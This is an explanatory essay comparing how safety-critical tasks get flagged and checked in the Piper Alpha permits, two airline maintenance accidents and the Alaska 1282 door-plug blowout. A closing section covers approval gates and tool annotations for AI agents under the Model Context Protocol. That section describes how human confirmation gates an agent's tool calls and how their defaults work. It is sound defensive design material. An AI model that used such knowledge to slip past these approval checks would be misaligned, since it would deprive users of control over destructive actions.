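Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also published a method for assessing tasks in which a human mistake could lead to a major accident, in its report OTO 1999/092. HSE's *Evaluation report on OTO 1999/092 Human factors assessment of safety critical tasks* describes a trial of the method on the Leadon offshore field development. The trial examined how usable the method was, what it typically cost and how people departed from it. The evaluation concluded that the method had many applications onshore and offshore, including maintenance.

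HSE's human factors guidance page, *Risk assessment*, still lists the report. It also recommends a qualitative framework from HSE's toolkit for inspectors and adds that a quantitative approach may suit some major hazard industries. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, advises in *Critical task analysis* (2026) that efforts to control human error should go mainly to tasks within the measures that are critical to preventing or limiting an accident.

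By that principle, removing PSV-504 clearly ranks high, because the job takes away a protective device, opens a pipe that normally holds condensate and leaves a temporary plate as the only barrier if someone starts the pump. Starting a standby pump after maintenance should rank high too. But a screening team could list "recertify relief valve" and "restart standby pump" as separate tasks, analyse both carefully and still overlook what happens if the second begins before the first has ended. To catch this, the analysts would have to ask which other equipment must stay off until each task is finished.

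This work does not take prohibitively long. In one example from Risktec, the consultancy that published *The human factor*, screening took six days, including a workshop and the analysis after it. Three high-priority tasks then took about five days each, for a total of about 21 days. The recommendations included better valve labels, an extra check in a procedure and an interlock that stops a task from proceeding if a safety system is not engaged. The interlock comes closest to what pump A lacked, because it works even if the person doing the task has not read the right document.

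### Permits since Piper Alpha

According to Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, Cullen considered it neither necessary nor practicable to standardise permits across the industry, and the government's answer concerned harmonised systems instead. HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005) offers common terminology, partly to help people who travel from site to site, and principles that companies can use to assess their own systems. According to the news site BTW Media, these principles include cross-referencing and displaying permits and formally handing over work and equipment.

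HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* advises companies to plan for an overload of permits at the start of a shift, either by spreading the work out or by providing more people to authorise it. A company that moves from paper to electronic permits should assess the risks of the change and train staff in the permit process as well as the software. Software could have searched every pigeonhole on Piper Alpha at once, but it would have linked PSV-504 to pump A only if someone had entered the connection. AI agent software also has difficulty keeping a label attached from one step to the next.

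Physical tags depend on the same kind of information. Step Change in Safety's *Condensate released during pump commissioning* (2014) describes a platform where workers tagged every planned break into the pipework. The scope of the work changed during a shutdown, and a valve originally meant to stay closed had to be open. The operations drawing still showed it as closed and undisturbed, so nobody fitted a tag. An inspection on foot and a nitrogen test also missed it. When operators started up the condensate pump, 0.8 kilograms escaped, less than a thirtieth of Cullen's estimate. They stopped the pump at once, and the gas detectors shut down the platform.

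## Two airline accidents and the list of second inspections

Airline mechanics often work at night on aircraft that fly in the morning, and like the workers on Piper Alpha, they hand unfinished jobs from one shift to the next. Aviation rules require a second person to inspect some jobs before the aircraft flies, but somebody first has to put those jobs on a list. In June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet, and in September 1991 a Continental Express turboprop lost part of its tail and broke up. Mechanics had just worked on both parts, and neither airline treated the work as needing a second inspection.

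### How a job gets onto the list

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated the first accident. Its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992) says many airlines let one authorised engineer do most jobs and sign for them without an independent check. Factories also let workers certify their own output, but they normally test the product before it leaves, whereas some aircraft parts get their first real test in flight. The AAIB also raised the argument that engineers are unlikely to spot their own mistakes because they expect the work to be right.

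Inspecting every job twice would take a lot of skilled workers' time, so regulators require a second inspection only where a mistake could be disastrous. British rules required a duplicate inspection after work on an aircraft's control systems. In September 1985 the rules added "vital points", defined as any point at which "a single mal-assembly could lead to catastrophe", meaning deaths or the loss of the aircraft.

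American rules left more to the airline, which had to list its required inspection items in its maintenance manual. Under section 135.427 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the list had to include at least the work that could endanger the aircraft if someone did it badly or used the wrong parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the manual.

### The windscreen on flight 5390

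British Airways flight 5390 left Birmingham for Malaga on 10 June 1990 with 87 people on board. At about 17,300 feet the left windscreen blew out and the escaping air pulled the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed at Southampton, 22 minutes after the windscreen failed. The captain had broken bones and frostbite, but everyone survived.

A shift maintenance manager had replaced the windscreen 27 hours earlier, and the aircraft had not flown since. Of the 90 bolts he used, 84 were about 0.026 inches too thin, and six were the right thickness but a tenth of an inch too short.

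He was two people short that night and did the job himself between about 3 and 5 a.m., on his first night shift in about five weeks. Nobody needed the aircraft the next day, but a team was coming to wash it at 6:30 and he wanted it ready for them.

Many of the old bolts were damaged or corroded, so he decided to replace them. He correctly identified their type by matching one against the stock in the store, without looking up the part number in the parts catalogue. The old bolts were too short, though they had held the previous windscreen for four years. The storekeeper told him that the job took a longer bolt but did not insist. The store had only a handful of the type he wanted, so he drove to an unsupervised store across the airfield. In poor light, he picked out bolts that looked the same but were one size thinner.

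The thin bolts had the same thread spacing as the right ones, so they still engaged with the nuts. The manual specified a tightening torque of 15 pound-force inches, but the manager chose 20 because he had often found these bolts loose at later checks. In tests after the accident, thin bolts slipped in the nuts at an average of 4.7 pound-force inches and never exceeded 12. The manager's screwdriver had a clutch that releases at the set torque, and he apparently mistook the threads slipping for the clutch releasing. He was also leaning across the aircraft's nose with one hand covering the bolt head, so he could not see what was happening.

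The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would have had "a high probability of detecting the error". The thin bolts had smaller heads, which sat too deep in their holes and left a visible ring of empty space. British Airways later checked the rest of its One-Eleven fleet by eye, using the size of the bolt heads.

The same inspection might well have missed bolts that were too short but otherwise correct, since their heads look the same from outside. Checks after the accident found 41 short bolts on two other British Airways One-Elevens and 107 on two belonging to another airline.

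### One mistake and 84 bolts

British rules did not require a duplicate inspection of the windscreen. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, said a vital point was a single point, usually in a control system, and that the term did not cover parts with many fasteners. The rules also made the definition optional for larger aircraft whose designs were certified before 1986, including the One-Eleven. The manufacturer told investigators it would not have expected the windscreen to count as a vital point even without this exemption.

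The CAA's reading makes sense if bolts fail one at a time. The One-Eleven's windscreen had 90 bolts mainly to stop air leaking past the seal. Far fewer could have withstood the cabin pressure, so several bad bolts would not have mattered. But the manager chose 84 bolts in one visit to the store, and a single mistake affected nearly all of them. Nuclear risk engineers would call this a common-cause failure. The criterion accounted for the number of fasteners but not for how many a single decision could affect.

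The AAIB recommended that the CAA review its interpretation of "single mal-assembly", the exemption for older designs, and the practice of letting engineers certify safety-critical work that nobody tests before flight.

It is reasonable to argue against widening the criterion very far. The AAIB thought the windscreen might have been the only critical part of the aircraft on which this sequence of errors could have gone unnoticed. The job meant replacing most of the bolts at once, using general-purpose bolts from an open store, and the wrong ones happened to fit the nuts. The windscreen was also fitted from outside, so cabin pressure pushed it off the aircraft instead of holding it in place. If the AAIB was right, a much longer list would mostly have added inspections of jobs that were already safe. However, the thread match was not unique, because investigators found three neighbouring pairs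 among the bolt sizes commonly used on aircraft in which the smaller bolt could engage the larger one's nut.

The missing inspection mattered more because the shift manager did the work himself. He normally reviewed other engineers' work, but nobody on the night shift reviewed his. The AAIB judged that his short cuts were typical of how he worked, despite his exemplary record, and that the airline's quality checks had missed this because they never included direct observation of shift managers at work.

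### The screws on flight 2574

Continental Express flight 2574 was descending towards Houston on 11 September 1991 when the front edge of its left tailplane (horizontal stabilizer) tore off. The tailplane pushes down on the tail to keep the aircraft level. Without this force, the nose dropped violently, the aircraft broke up and all 14 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that all 47 screws along the top of the detached edge were missing (*Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup*, 1992).

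The night before, the airline had planned to replace the de-icing boots, strips bonded to the front edges of the tailplane. To change a boot, mechanics must remove the whole front edge, which has about 47 screws along the top and the same number underneath.

Two evening-shift mechanics began on the right side. An inspector who had finished his own work offered to help. He climbed onto the tailplane, about 20 feet above the ground, and removed the top screws from the right side and then from the left. The bottom screws on the left stayed in. The night shift then took over and decided to replace only the right boot and leave the left for another night. They did not know that anyone had touched the left side, though they could have found out in several ways.

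| Possible warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Work cards | The evening supervisor did not hand them out because they belonged to the night shift's package, so the mechanics recorded nothing on them |
| Supervisors' handover | The night supervisor asked a supervisor who was in charge of a different aircraft. He looked up at the tail and said that nobody had started on the left side |
| Inspectors' handover sheet | The night inspector read it about 25 minutes before the evening inspector wrote his entry |
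| Mechanics' handover | An evening mechanic briefed a night mechanic, who then got a different assignment. He said he told a colleague, who did not recall it |
| Bag of removed screws | A night mechanic used screws from it on the right side and thought nothing of the dozen or so left over |

Before releasing the aircraft, the night supervisor looked at the back of the card for the left boot. It was blank, so he assumed nobody had worked on the left side. But a blank card could mean that nobody had started the job or that nobody had written it down. Decades later, investigators faced the same ambiguity with the missing removal record at Boeing's factory.

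The aircraft flew to Laredo that morning without trouble, at no more than 216 knots. On the way back it reached 260 knots, which was within its limits but put much more load on the loose edge.

### What "stabilizers" meant

The airline's list of required inspection items included "Stabilizers", and its manual applied the requirement to "any work performed on those items". But the airline's managers and inspectors said that changing a boot did not count. They regarded the boot and front edge as a separate, non-structural assembly and argued that the manufacturer, Embraer, or the FAA should have said so if they wanted it on the list. Embraer replied that the assembly was clearly part of the stabilizer and that the airline had a duty to set up procedures to carry out the designated inspections on time.

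The NTSB agreed with Embraer about this job, though on narrower grounds. A boot alone would not need a required inspection, but changing one means removing the front edge, which is critical to flight. The board accepted that the danger might not have been obvious before the accident, but said engineering analysis could have predicted it. It also asked the FAA to work with airlines and manufacturers on more specific lists.

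The two accidents exposed different weaknesses. Under the CAA's reading, the criterion was too narrow to include the windscreen, so British Airways staff were right to leave it off the list, and training them in the criterion would not have helped. The American criterion was broad enough to cover the stabilizer's front edge, and the airline's own list arguably included it, but staff read the word "Stabilizers" more narrowly than the manufacturer did. Naming the job as well as the part, for example "removal of the stabilizer's front edge", could have solved the Houston problem. At Salem, by contrast, the trip breakers were missing from the equipment list.

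Even a clearer list might not have saved flight 2574. The NTSB concluded that a required inspection would have brought proper quality control to the work. But the night shift had postponed the left boot and believed that nobody had started it, so they had no finished work on that side to inspect. An inspector who checked the right side thoroughly, with a good light, might have noticed the empty holes on the left. That check would have been reliable only if the evening shift had recorded that they had opened both sides.

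### Lauber's dissent

The NTSB's majority found that the probable cause was the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures. It listed the airline management's failure to enforce those procedures and the FAA's failure to notice as contributing factors.

John Lauber, one of the board's members, dissented because he thought management's failure was itself a cause. Mechanics, inspectors and supervisors on two shifts had all departed from the manual, and he thought that was too many people for an isolated lapse. Other employees had earlier balanced an elevator (the movable part of the tailplane) on homemade blocks and skipped required steps after an engine was overloaded. He also pointed out that management had not filled the lead mechanic and lead inspector positions described in the manual. He thought the resulting confusion over who was in charge did more to cause the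 accident than any other factor.

Some of the evidence supports the majority. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline did not consider the unfilled lead mechanic post a violation, because supervisors did that work at Houston. An FAA team that inspected the airline after the accident found very few safety deficiencies and praised its internal evaluation programme. The NTSB doubted that this inspection was thorough enough, and Lauber noted that the board's own review of maintenance records had stopped early to make way for it.

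Lauber has the stronger argument on the inspection list. A mechanic can forget to fill in a card, but management decides what the list covers and how staff should read it. Lauber found it "very disturbing" that senior maintenance staff apparently did not understand how important the front edge of a tailplane is. The supervisors' confusion also fits his account, since the night supervisor got a wrong answer from someone who was not in charge of the aircraft.

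### When the second inspection fails

Inspectors miss things too, which is an objection to relying on second inspections. Flight 2574 offers some evidence for it. An inspector signed for the work on the right boot, and the work cards had "Yes" circled in the box for a required inspection. But he believed that boots were not on the list, so he only walked around the tail and did not inspect the final installation. He had also been on top of the tailplane earlier, helping to fit the right side, and in the dark he had not seen the empty screw holes on the left.

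The flag on the cards was therefore correct, but the person who was supposed to act on it thought it was wrong. The inspector was also checking work that he had helped to do. His evening colleague had also given up his independence when he removed the screws, and the NTSB observed that this colleague had effectively become another mechanic.

This is still weak evidence against required inspections, because the inspector did not carry one out. Air Midwest flight 5481 is a better test. It crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003, killing all 21 people on board. A mechanic had wrongly adjusted the cables that control the elevators, and an inspector then did the required inspection and approved the work. The inspector had been training the mechanic during the job and had let him skip steps, one of which would probably have revealed the mistake.

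A second inspection adds little protection if the inspector took part in the work or shares the mechanic's assumptions. These accidents cannot show how often inspections fail, because investigators never see the mistakes that inspectors catch. The accident involving the windscreen bolts suggests that an independent inspection is most useful when the error is visible and the inspector has good light and access.

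### The rules today

The American test is essentially unchanged since 1991, and the airline still writes its own list. Scheduled airlines with aircraft the size of flight 2574's now come under part 121 of the federal aviation rules, where section 121.369 sets the same standard. Nobody may perform a required inspection of their own work, and the airline must have procedures to ensure that mechanics finish any job interrupted by a shift change before the aircraft returns to service.

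European Union Regulation 1321/2014 defines a "critical maintenance task" as assembling or disturbing any system or part where a mistake could directly endanger the flight. After such a task, the maintenance organisation must use a method designed to catch errors, usually an inspection by an independent qualified person. Official guidance lets the person who did the work reinspect it only in unforeseen circumstances, when nobody else suitable is available.

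The European definition would cover both the One-Eleven's windscreen and the tailplane's front edge, because it does not depend on how many fasteners a part has. But the examples in the guidance are mostly work on flight controls, stability systems, engines and propellers. A maintenance organisation that treated those examples as the whole list could still leave out a windscreen.

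## Alaska Airlines 1282: the removal record that was never opened

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of the side of the plane. The nearly new Boeing 737-9 was climbing through 14,830 feet with 177 people on board. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, but the escaping air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy in the row in front. The pilots landed back at Portland 14 minutes later. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

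The four bolts that should have secured the panel were missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces their loss to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where somebody opened the panel in September 2023 so that other workers could replace rivets. Unlike the British rules on the One-Eleven's windscreen, Boeing's rules covered this job. They required a removal record, which would have called for an inspection, but nobody created one.

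### The plug and its four bolts

The 737-9 has an opening on each side behind the wing for an extra emergency exit. Airlines that install fewer seats don't need the exit, so the manufacturer can fill the opening with a plug, which is lighter and simpler than a door. An ordinary wall panel covers the plug inside the cabin.

Twelve stops along the edges of the plug press against matching stops on the frame and keep the plug from moving outward. The plug can come out only after sliding up far enough to clear the frame's stops. Four bolts keep it from sliding up, two near the hinges at the bottom and two in the guide tracks at the top. To open the plug, a worker takes out all four bolts, lifts the plug and tips the top outward.

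This design could tolerate the loss of one bolt. Boeing's engineers calculated that either lower bolt alone would have held the plug down, and that the two upper bolts together would have kept it from clearing the stops. But opening the plug means removing all four bolts, so a worker who forgets to refit them leaves it with none of this protection. The One-Eleven's windscreen had the same weakness.

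Friction kept the unbolted plug in place for a while. When investigators took the bolts out of the plug on the other side of the aircraft, they needed an upward force of more than 150 pounds to move it. The vibration and flexing of normal flight probably shifted the left plug little by little over the aircraft's 154 flights. Lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near its seal showed that it had risen in stages. Just before the plug came free, the gap beneath it would have been only about half an inch wider than normal, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot on a routine walk-round would not readily have noticed it.

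Nobody found the bolts, but there is strong evidence that they were missing before the flight. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had torn past them. Faint washer marks showed that bolts had once been installed, and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had recorded closing the plug on 28 July 2023.

### What a removal record does

When workers at Renton finish an installation, they sign for it and, where the plan requires, an inspector accepts it. If someone later removes the part, the acceptance stays on file even though it no longer describes the aircraft. Boeing corrects this with removal records. Its instruction "Perform Part or Assembly Removal" requires one, with some exceptions, whenever someone removes, loosens or takes apart an accepted installation.

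A removal record cancels the earlier acceptance. It also lists the steps needed to restore the installation and who must sign for each, with quality assurance signing last. For the plug, those steps would have included refitting the bolts.

The factory's production software links a removal record to the work plan that led to the removal, and it blocks the final signature on a plan while any linked problem is open. A removal record for the plug should therefore have blocked the final signature on the "OK to Install Blankets" plan until workers had refitted the bolts and an inspector had signed for them.

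All these protections depend on somebody creating the record, as in the one-flag calculation. The default class at Renton was also unusually lenient. An installation still counted as accepted if somebody disturbed it without creating a record, so nobody who checked the software had a reason to ask about it. At Salem, a planner who couldn't find a breaker on the equipment list was at least supposed to ask the engineering department.

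### Twenty days and five rivets

The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing workers checking it before the insulation blankets went in found five damaged rivets in the frame just ahead of the left plug. They reported the fault and wrote a repair order. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed the rivets, so Spirit's staff at Renton had to replace them. Only Boeing employees could remove parts to give Spirit's staff access.

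The two companies then disagreed about the repair. On 6 September a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit signed off the rivets as replaced. Boeing's inspectors found that somebody had painted over them instead, and Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused two aircraft. On 8 September Spirit declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that judgement on 11 September. Meanwhile the aircraft kept moving along the production line, and workers fitted wall panels and seats everywhere except beside the plug.

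By Sunday 17 September the aircraft had reached the last of the ten factory positions. Staff discussed delayed work in an online tracker, and that afternoon they escalated the rivet problem to the highest of the tracker's three management levels. An entry at 18:15 reads, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." One manager had learned that the fuselage had a plug instead of a door. She found that nobody available could open it and decided the job would have to wait for the door team's weekday shift.

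At 07:00 on Monday, another entry recorded the door manager's message that a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open before 11:00. During the second shift, a team leader from another department had to move a stand beside the aircraft and found the plug lying open on it. He pulled the plug up with a strap and left it hanging in the frame.

The plug was still open at 17:09 on Tuesday. At about 18:39, Boeing workers texting about refitting the interior shared a photograph that shows it closed. Three of the four bolt positions are visible, and all three are empty. Only door team members were allowed to close a plug, and none of them was on duty.

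Workers finished the wall panels that day. On 20 September a Boeing quality inspector gave "OK to Install Blankets" its final sign-off. She told investigators that she had checked that every step related to the rivet repair was signed, but had not looked at the aircraft. If she had, she would have seen only a wall panel. Her check was correct for the work listed in the plan, which included the rivet repair but not the plug.

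Another safeguard on the same plan might have worked without a removal record. When part of a plan has to wait, Boeing workers use a "short stamp" to sign off what they have finished. On 1 September they stamped every step except the last, without making clear that the area around the plug would need another inspection. The NTSB thinks a correct stamp might have led someone to check again for faults such as open holes and notice the missing bolts. That is far from certain, because the workers installing the wall panels had stamped their own plan correctly and still covered the plug when they came back to finish the area beside it.

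### Nobody said who opened it

The door manager, a team lead and three other door workers had logged in with their badges at the fuselage on the Monday morning. None of them had ever opened a plug. The lead said that the manager had asked him to open a "mid door", then corrected himself and said it was probably a plug. The lead replied that he did not have the special tools a plug needed. The manager wrote that he did not remember asking for the plug to be opened. No one who gave a statement or interview said they knew who had opened the plug or who had finally closed it. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

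The person who does a removal typically creates the record, so without the record it was unclear who should have written it. The NTSB could not establish whether that person was unaware of the rule, misunderstood it or ignored it. Its explanation of the omission describes only the conditions that made such a mistake more likely.

### An instruction with more exceptions than directions

The removal instruction was one of these conditions. In September 2023 it was more than 50 pages long, linked to other instructions, and contained more exceptions to the record requirement than directions to create a record. Boeing executives described it as unwieldy. The NTSB argues that people given a cumbersome tool tend to choose the easiest option, so workers who struggle with the instruction may wrongly conclude that they don't need a record. A long list of exceptions makes this mistake easier, because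 a reader in a hurry can stop at the first one that seems to fit.

This explains Boeing's long history of removal problems better than it explains the missing record for the plug. All the door workers investigators interviewed had created removal records before. The least experienced had done so only "once or twice", but he understood that taking hardware off an installation generally required one. That rule of thumb was enough to tell that removing the plug required a record, without consulting the 50 pages. Somebody had also entered the requirement in the tracker the evening before.

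But the tracker only carried messages, so an entry there could not stop the job. A removal record in the production software would have held up the final sign-off. As with the valve permit on Piper Alpha, the warning was correct but was recorded where it had no effect on the work.

The word "door" may also have misled people. A real exit door opens with a handle and nothing comes off the aircraft, so opening one presumably needs no removal record. The tracker entries called the plug a "mid exit door" or just a "door", and the Sunday entry left undecided whether a removal was needed. A manager who thought the job was to open a door would have had little reason to ask for a record. This is only a guess, and it doesn't apply to the mechanic, who must have noticed four bolts coming out.

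### One experienced worker, on leave

Between the start of 2022 and the accident aircraft's arrival, Renton recorded opening a plug on only six aircraft, roughly one in a hundred, while building at least 30 a month. A man with about 25 years' experience of 737 doors usually did the work and created the removal record. He had shown one or perhaps two colleagues how to open and close a plug. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September.

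The other four door workers whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years. They had learned by following more experienced colleagues. Boeing neither listed the tasks they had to master nor recorded what each had practised, so a manager looking for a substitute had no document to consult. For this job, Boeing relied largely on one employee's memory and good habits to get a removal record opened.

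This had become riskier as the workforce became less experienced. Boeing had cut 737 production after two fatal crashes and again during the pandemic, and from 2022 it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% a decade earlier to 25–30%. Boeing had not assessed how this might affect quality.

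### Counting what nobody wrote down

In January 2024 a search of the production software found removal records for 62 cases, on 28 aircraft, in which someone had opened or removed a plug since 2018. Twenty-four cases, on 15 aircraft, began at Renton. The other 38, on 13 aircraft, began after the aircraft had left the factory, at places such as delivery centres and storage sites.

The search identified openings by their paperwork, so it could hardly have found one without a record, and its result is not evidence of perfect compliance. The opening that led to the accident is not among the 62. Adding it gives one unrecorded opening in 63, or 1.6%. For Renton alone the figure is one in 25, or 4%. Both are minimums, since this opening was discovered only because the plug fell off. If workers had opened plugs on nine other occasions without a record and refitted the bolts, the true share would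 be 10 in 72, or 14%, and the search would still have returned 62.

Physical inspections give better evidence, though about how often bolts were missing. After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of this type pending inspection of their plugs. By mid-February, airlines had inspected 169 and found all the bolts in place, so missing bolts were rare. But the inspections could not show how many plugs workers had opened and properly closed without a record.

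Some evidence suggests that the missing record of the plug's removal was not an isolated omission. When Boeing reviewed the other work on the accident aircraft, it found that workers had also removed insulation blankets without documenting it. Nobody would have had much reason to look for this if the plug had stayed on.

An auditor could find more of these cases by starting from repair orders instead. Some repairs are impossible with the plug closed, so every order for one of them should have a matching removal record. The rivet order on the accident aircraft had none. The inspector who signed off the blanket plan told investigators that, under the correct process, a quality inspector should have decided when the rivet order was written whether the repair needed a removal and, if so, verified that a record was attached. Someone other than the mechanic would then have made the decision, more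 than two weeks before the plug was opened.

### Eleven revisions and 68 audit findings

Boeing knew its removal process was not working well, and it made 11 substantive revisions to the instruction between 2013 and 2023. One executive explained that when Boeing found people not following the instruction, the company tried to clarify it or add information, and the instruction became more complex over time. Each addition may have helped with the problem that prompted it, but it also gave everyone more to read.

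Boeing sent 12 quality alerts about the instruction between 2020 and 2023. One, dated 24 July 2023, eight weeks before somebody opened the plug, reminded all employees to document removals. The company had also started a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023, but had not finished it when the accident happened.

The FAA also knew of the problem. The instruction featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues from 2018 to 2023, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. Half of the 16 came from the 737 line. The cases included unauthorised removals of fire extinguisher lines and a wing panel that came off in flight. Earlier cases are hard to trace because the FAA normally destroyed such records five years after closing them.

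Sixteen issues in six years would be a tiny number if Boeing's workers made tens of thousands of removals, but a worrying one if they made a few hundred. The count also excludes issues that nobody noticed. It is more telling that similar faults kept returning after the FAA had accepted Boeing's corrections.

The FAA's audits did not draw attention to this pattern. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and reported 68 alleged violations, including 33 in manufacturing process control and 10 in document control. None of the 68 specifically cited the removal instruction, although inspectors told investigators that they knew about its history. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records could not identify repeated failures in one process. The FAA's risk tool rated Renton as high risk, but the factory's production volume,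 number of models and use of outside suppliers would always have been enough for that rating. Managers could tell from the rating that the factory needed frequent audits, but not that removals needed attention.

Some of the 68 findings may have involved removals without naming the instruction. Even an inspector auditing removals would probably have started with the removal records, which would not have included the plug. In the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said that the deficiencies behind the accident should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. Her criticism is fair for the troubled instruction, but this omission would have been very hard to find from the paperwork.

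### What Boeing changed

The changes since the accident differ in whether they still help when nobody creates a removal record.

| Change | Protection if nobody creates a record |
|---|---|
| Revised removal instruction and extra training | None, though omissions should be less common |
| Only specially trained staff can start a removal record | None |
| Caution placards on plugs during manufacture | Some, if the person opening the plug heeds the warning |
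| Bolt inspection on every new aircraft with plugs | Good, unless someone opens the plug afterwards |
| Redesigned plug | Good, once the aircraft has the new parts |

Boeing revised the instruction in June 2024 and added training on when and why a removal needs a record. It also changed the production software so that only people who had completed this training could start a removal record. This should make the records more accurate, but it restricts the wrong action, because a mechanic who can't start a record can still undo four bolts. If finding a trained colleague takes half an hour, the restriction might lead to a few more removals going unrecorded.

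New door workers must now watch each task on a list, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. This suits routine work, but if the list includes opening a door plug, there may be too few chances to practise. At the earlier pace of six aircraft in about 20 months, a worker who did every opening would need nearly three years to reach ten, assuming one opening per aircraft. Boeing could have trainees open plugs for practice, but each opening would disturb a sound installation.

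The bolt inspection is a stronger protection because it happens whether or not anybody has recorded a removal. In November 2024 the FAA approved two work plans that add it to the production of every aircraft with plugs. But the inspection needs to come late in production, because at Renton somebody opened the plug when the aircraft was already at the last factory position.

In a statement published with the report, NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have prevented a similar accident, even if workers had documented the removal and refitted the bolts on this aircraft. The rivet repair offers some support for his view, because a mechanic and an inspector both signed for work that nobody had done. It also offers some evidence against it, because Boeing's own inspectors found the painted rivets the same day. They knew to look at those rivets because there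 was a repair order for them.

### Safeguards that need no flag

The redesigned plug has two extra retention devices, which stop it from rising even if all four bolts are missing. Workers can't install the wall panel unless these devices are engaged. Lanyards also keep removed bolts attached to the plug or frame, so they hang in view until someone refits them.

These features would have helped in September 2023 even if no one knew the removal rules. The workers in the text exchange might have noticed bolts dangling beside the plug. If they hadn't, the wall panel would not have fitted until someone engaged the retention devices, and those would have held the plug in flight. Adding more bolts of the old kind would have helped much less, because the same person could have left them all out.

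A physical safeguard of this kind protects only the part it was designed for. Boeing's removal instruction applied to all its commercial production lines, and the company could not redesign every part that a worker might remove and forget to secure, so it still needs people to create a removal record for most of them. Redesign is most worthwhile where one mistake can leave a part with no fasteners, a panel then hides the mistake, and losing the part could destroy the aircraft.

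Redesign also takes time. An NTSB investigator said that the engineering was complete by June 2025 and that Boeing expected to start fitting the new plugs to new aircraft in 2026 (FlightGlobal, 2025). A service bulletin for aircraft already flying would follow. The NTSB recommended that Boeing finish certification and issue the bulletin, and that the FAA then require the retrofit.

It is unclear how far the retrofit has progressed. On 7 September 2026, the NTSB's investigation page, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, still called for the retrofit "once" the design was certified. But the page reproduces the recommendations as the board issued them, without their current status, so it doesn't show whether the design has been certified since they were issued.

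The FAA has relaxed part of its oversight of Boeing. From September 2025, the agency and Boeing took alternate weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months and returned the task to Boeing from 20 July. The certificates cover individual aircraft and do not show that the FAA has approved the new plug. The comparison is reasonable evidence about faults that inspectors can see or trace in the records, but in either set of weeks they could have missed a part that someone had removed and replaced without a record.

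## Permission classes in AI agent software

A mechanic at Boeing's factory could undo four bolts without using the software that was supposed to delay the final signature. An AI agent, by contrast, can act only through tool calls, and each call passes through a program that can stop it. Developers sort tools and actions into classes to specify which calls the program should stop.

### From a request to a tool call

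Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old files from a shared folder and then email a colleague. The language model cannot delete a file itself, so it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as a file name. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source agent framework from Midea, presents this process as a loop of thought, action and observation. The loop repeats until the model judges that the task is complete or it cannot continue.

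Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how a client, the program the user runs, communicates with a server, the program that offers the tools. The client requests a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

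The obvious place for an approval gate is in the client, after the model chooses a tool and before the client sends the call. In the example, the client could list the files the agent is about to delete and wait for the user to agree. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show users its details before sending it.

A server can also require confirmation before it carries out a call. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol introduced a way for a server to answer a call by asking for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm any query that would delete data. The server is a sensible place for this check because it can examine the query itself. The release also puts each tool's name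 in the request header, so a gateway between client and server can refuse a call without reading the rest of it.

### Four annotations and their defaults

The developer of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach annotations to each tool. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, with the default value of each.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | Possible use by the client |
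|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| Destructive | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Repeatable ("idempotent") | Can the client safely make the same call again? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside people, systems or content? | Yes | Check the result for untrusted content if yes |

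A client that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, so a developer who forgets the annotations causes extra prompts but removes no protection. Boeing's default for unrecorded removals had the opposite effect. The safeguard depends on the client, though, and according to the March post, clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The annotations also describe the whole tool, not the individual call. The specification gives the example of a tool that runs any database query it receives, so a query that reads one row carries the same annotations as one that deletes a table. The IAEA's guidance avoids this problem by grading activities as well as equipment. Under MCP, a developer who labels such a tool honestly has to mark it as destructive, and users then see a warning even before harmless queries. MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group is considering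 whether annotations should be able to change while an agent is running.

### Missing and false labels

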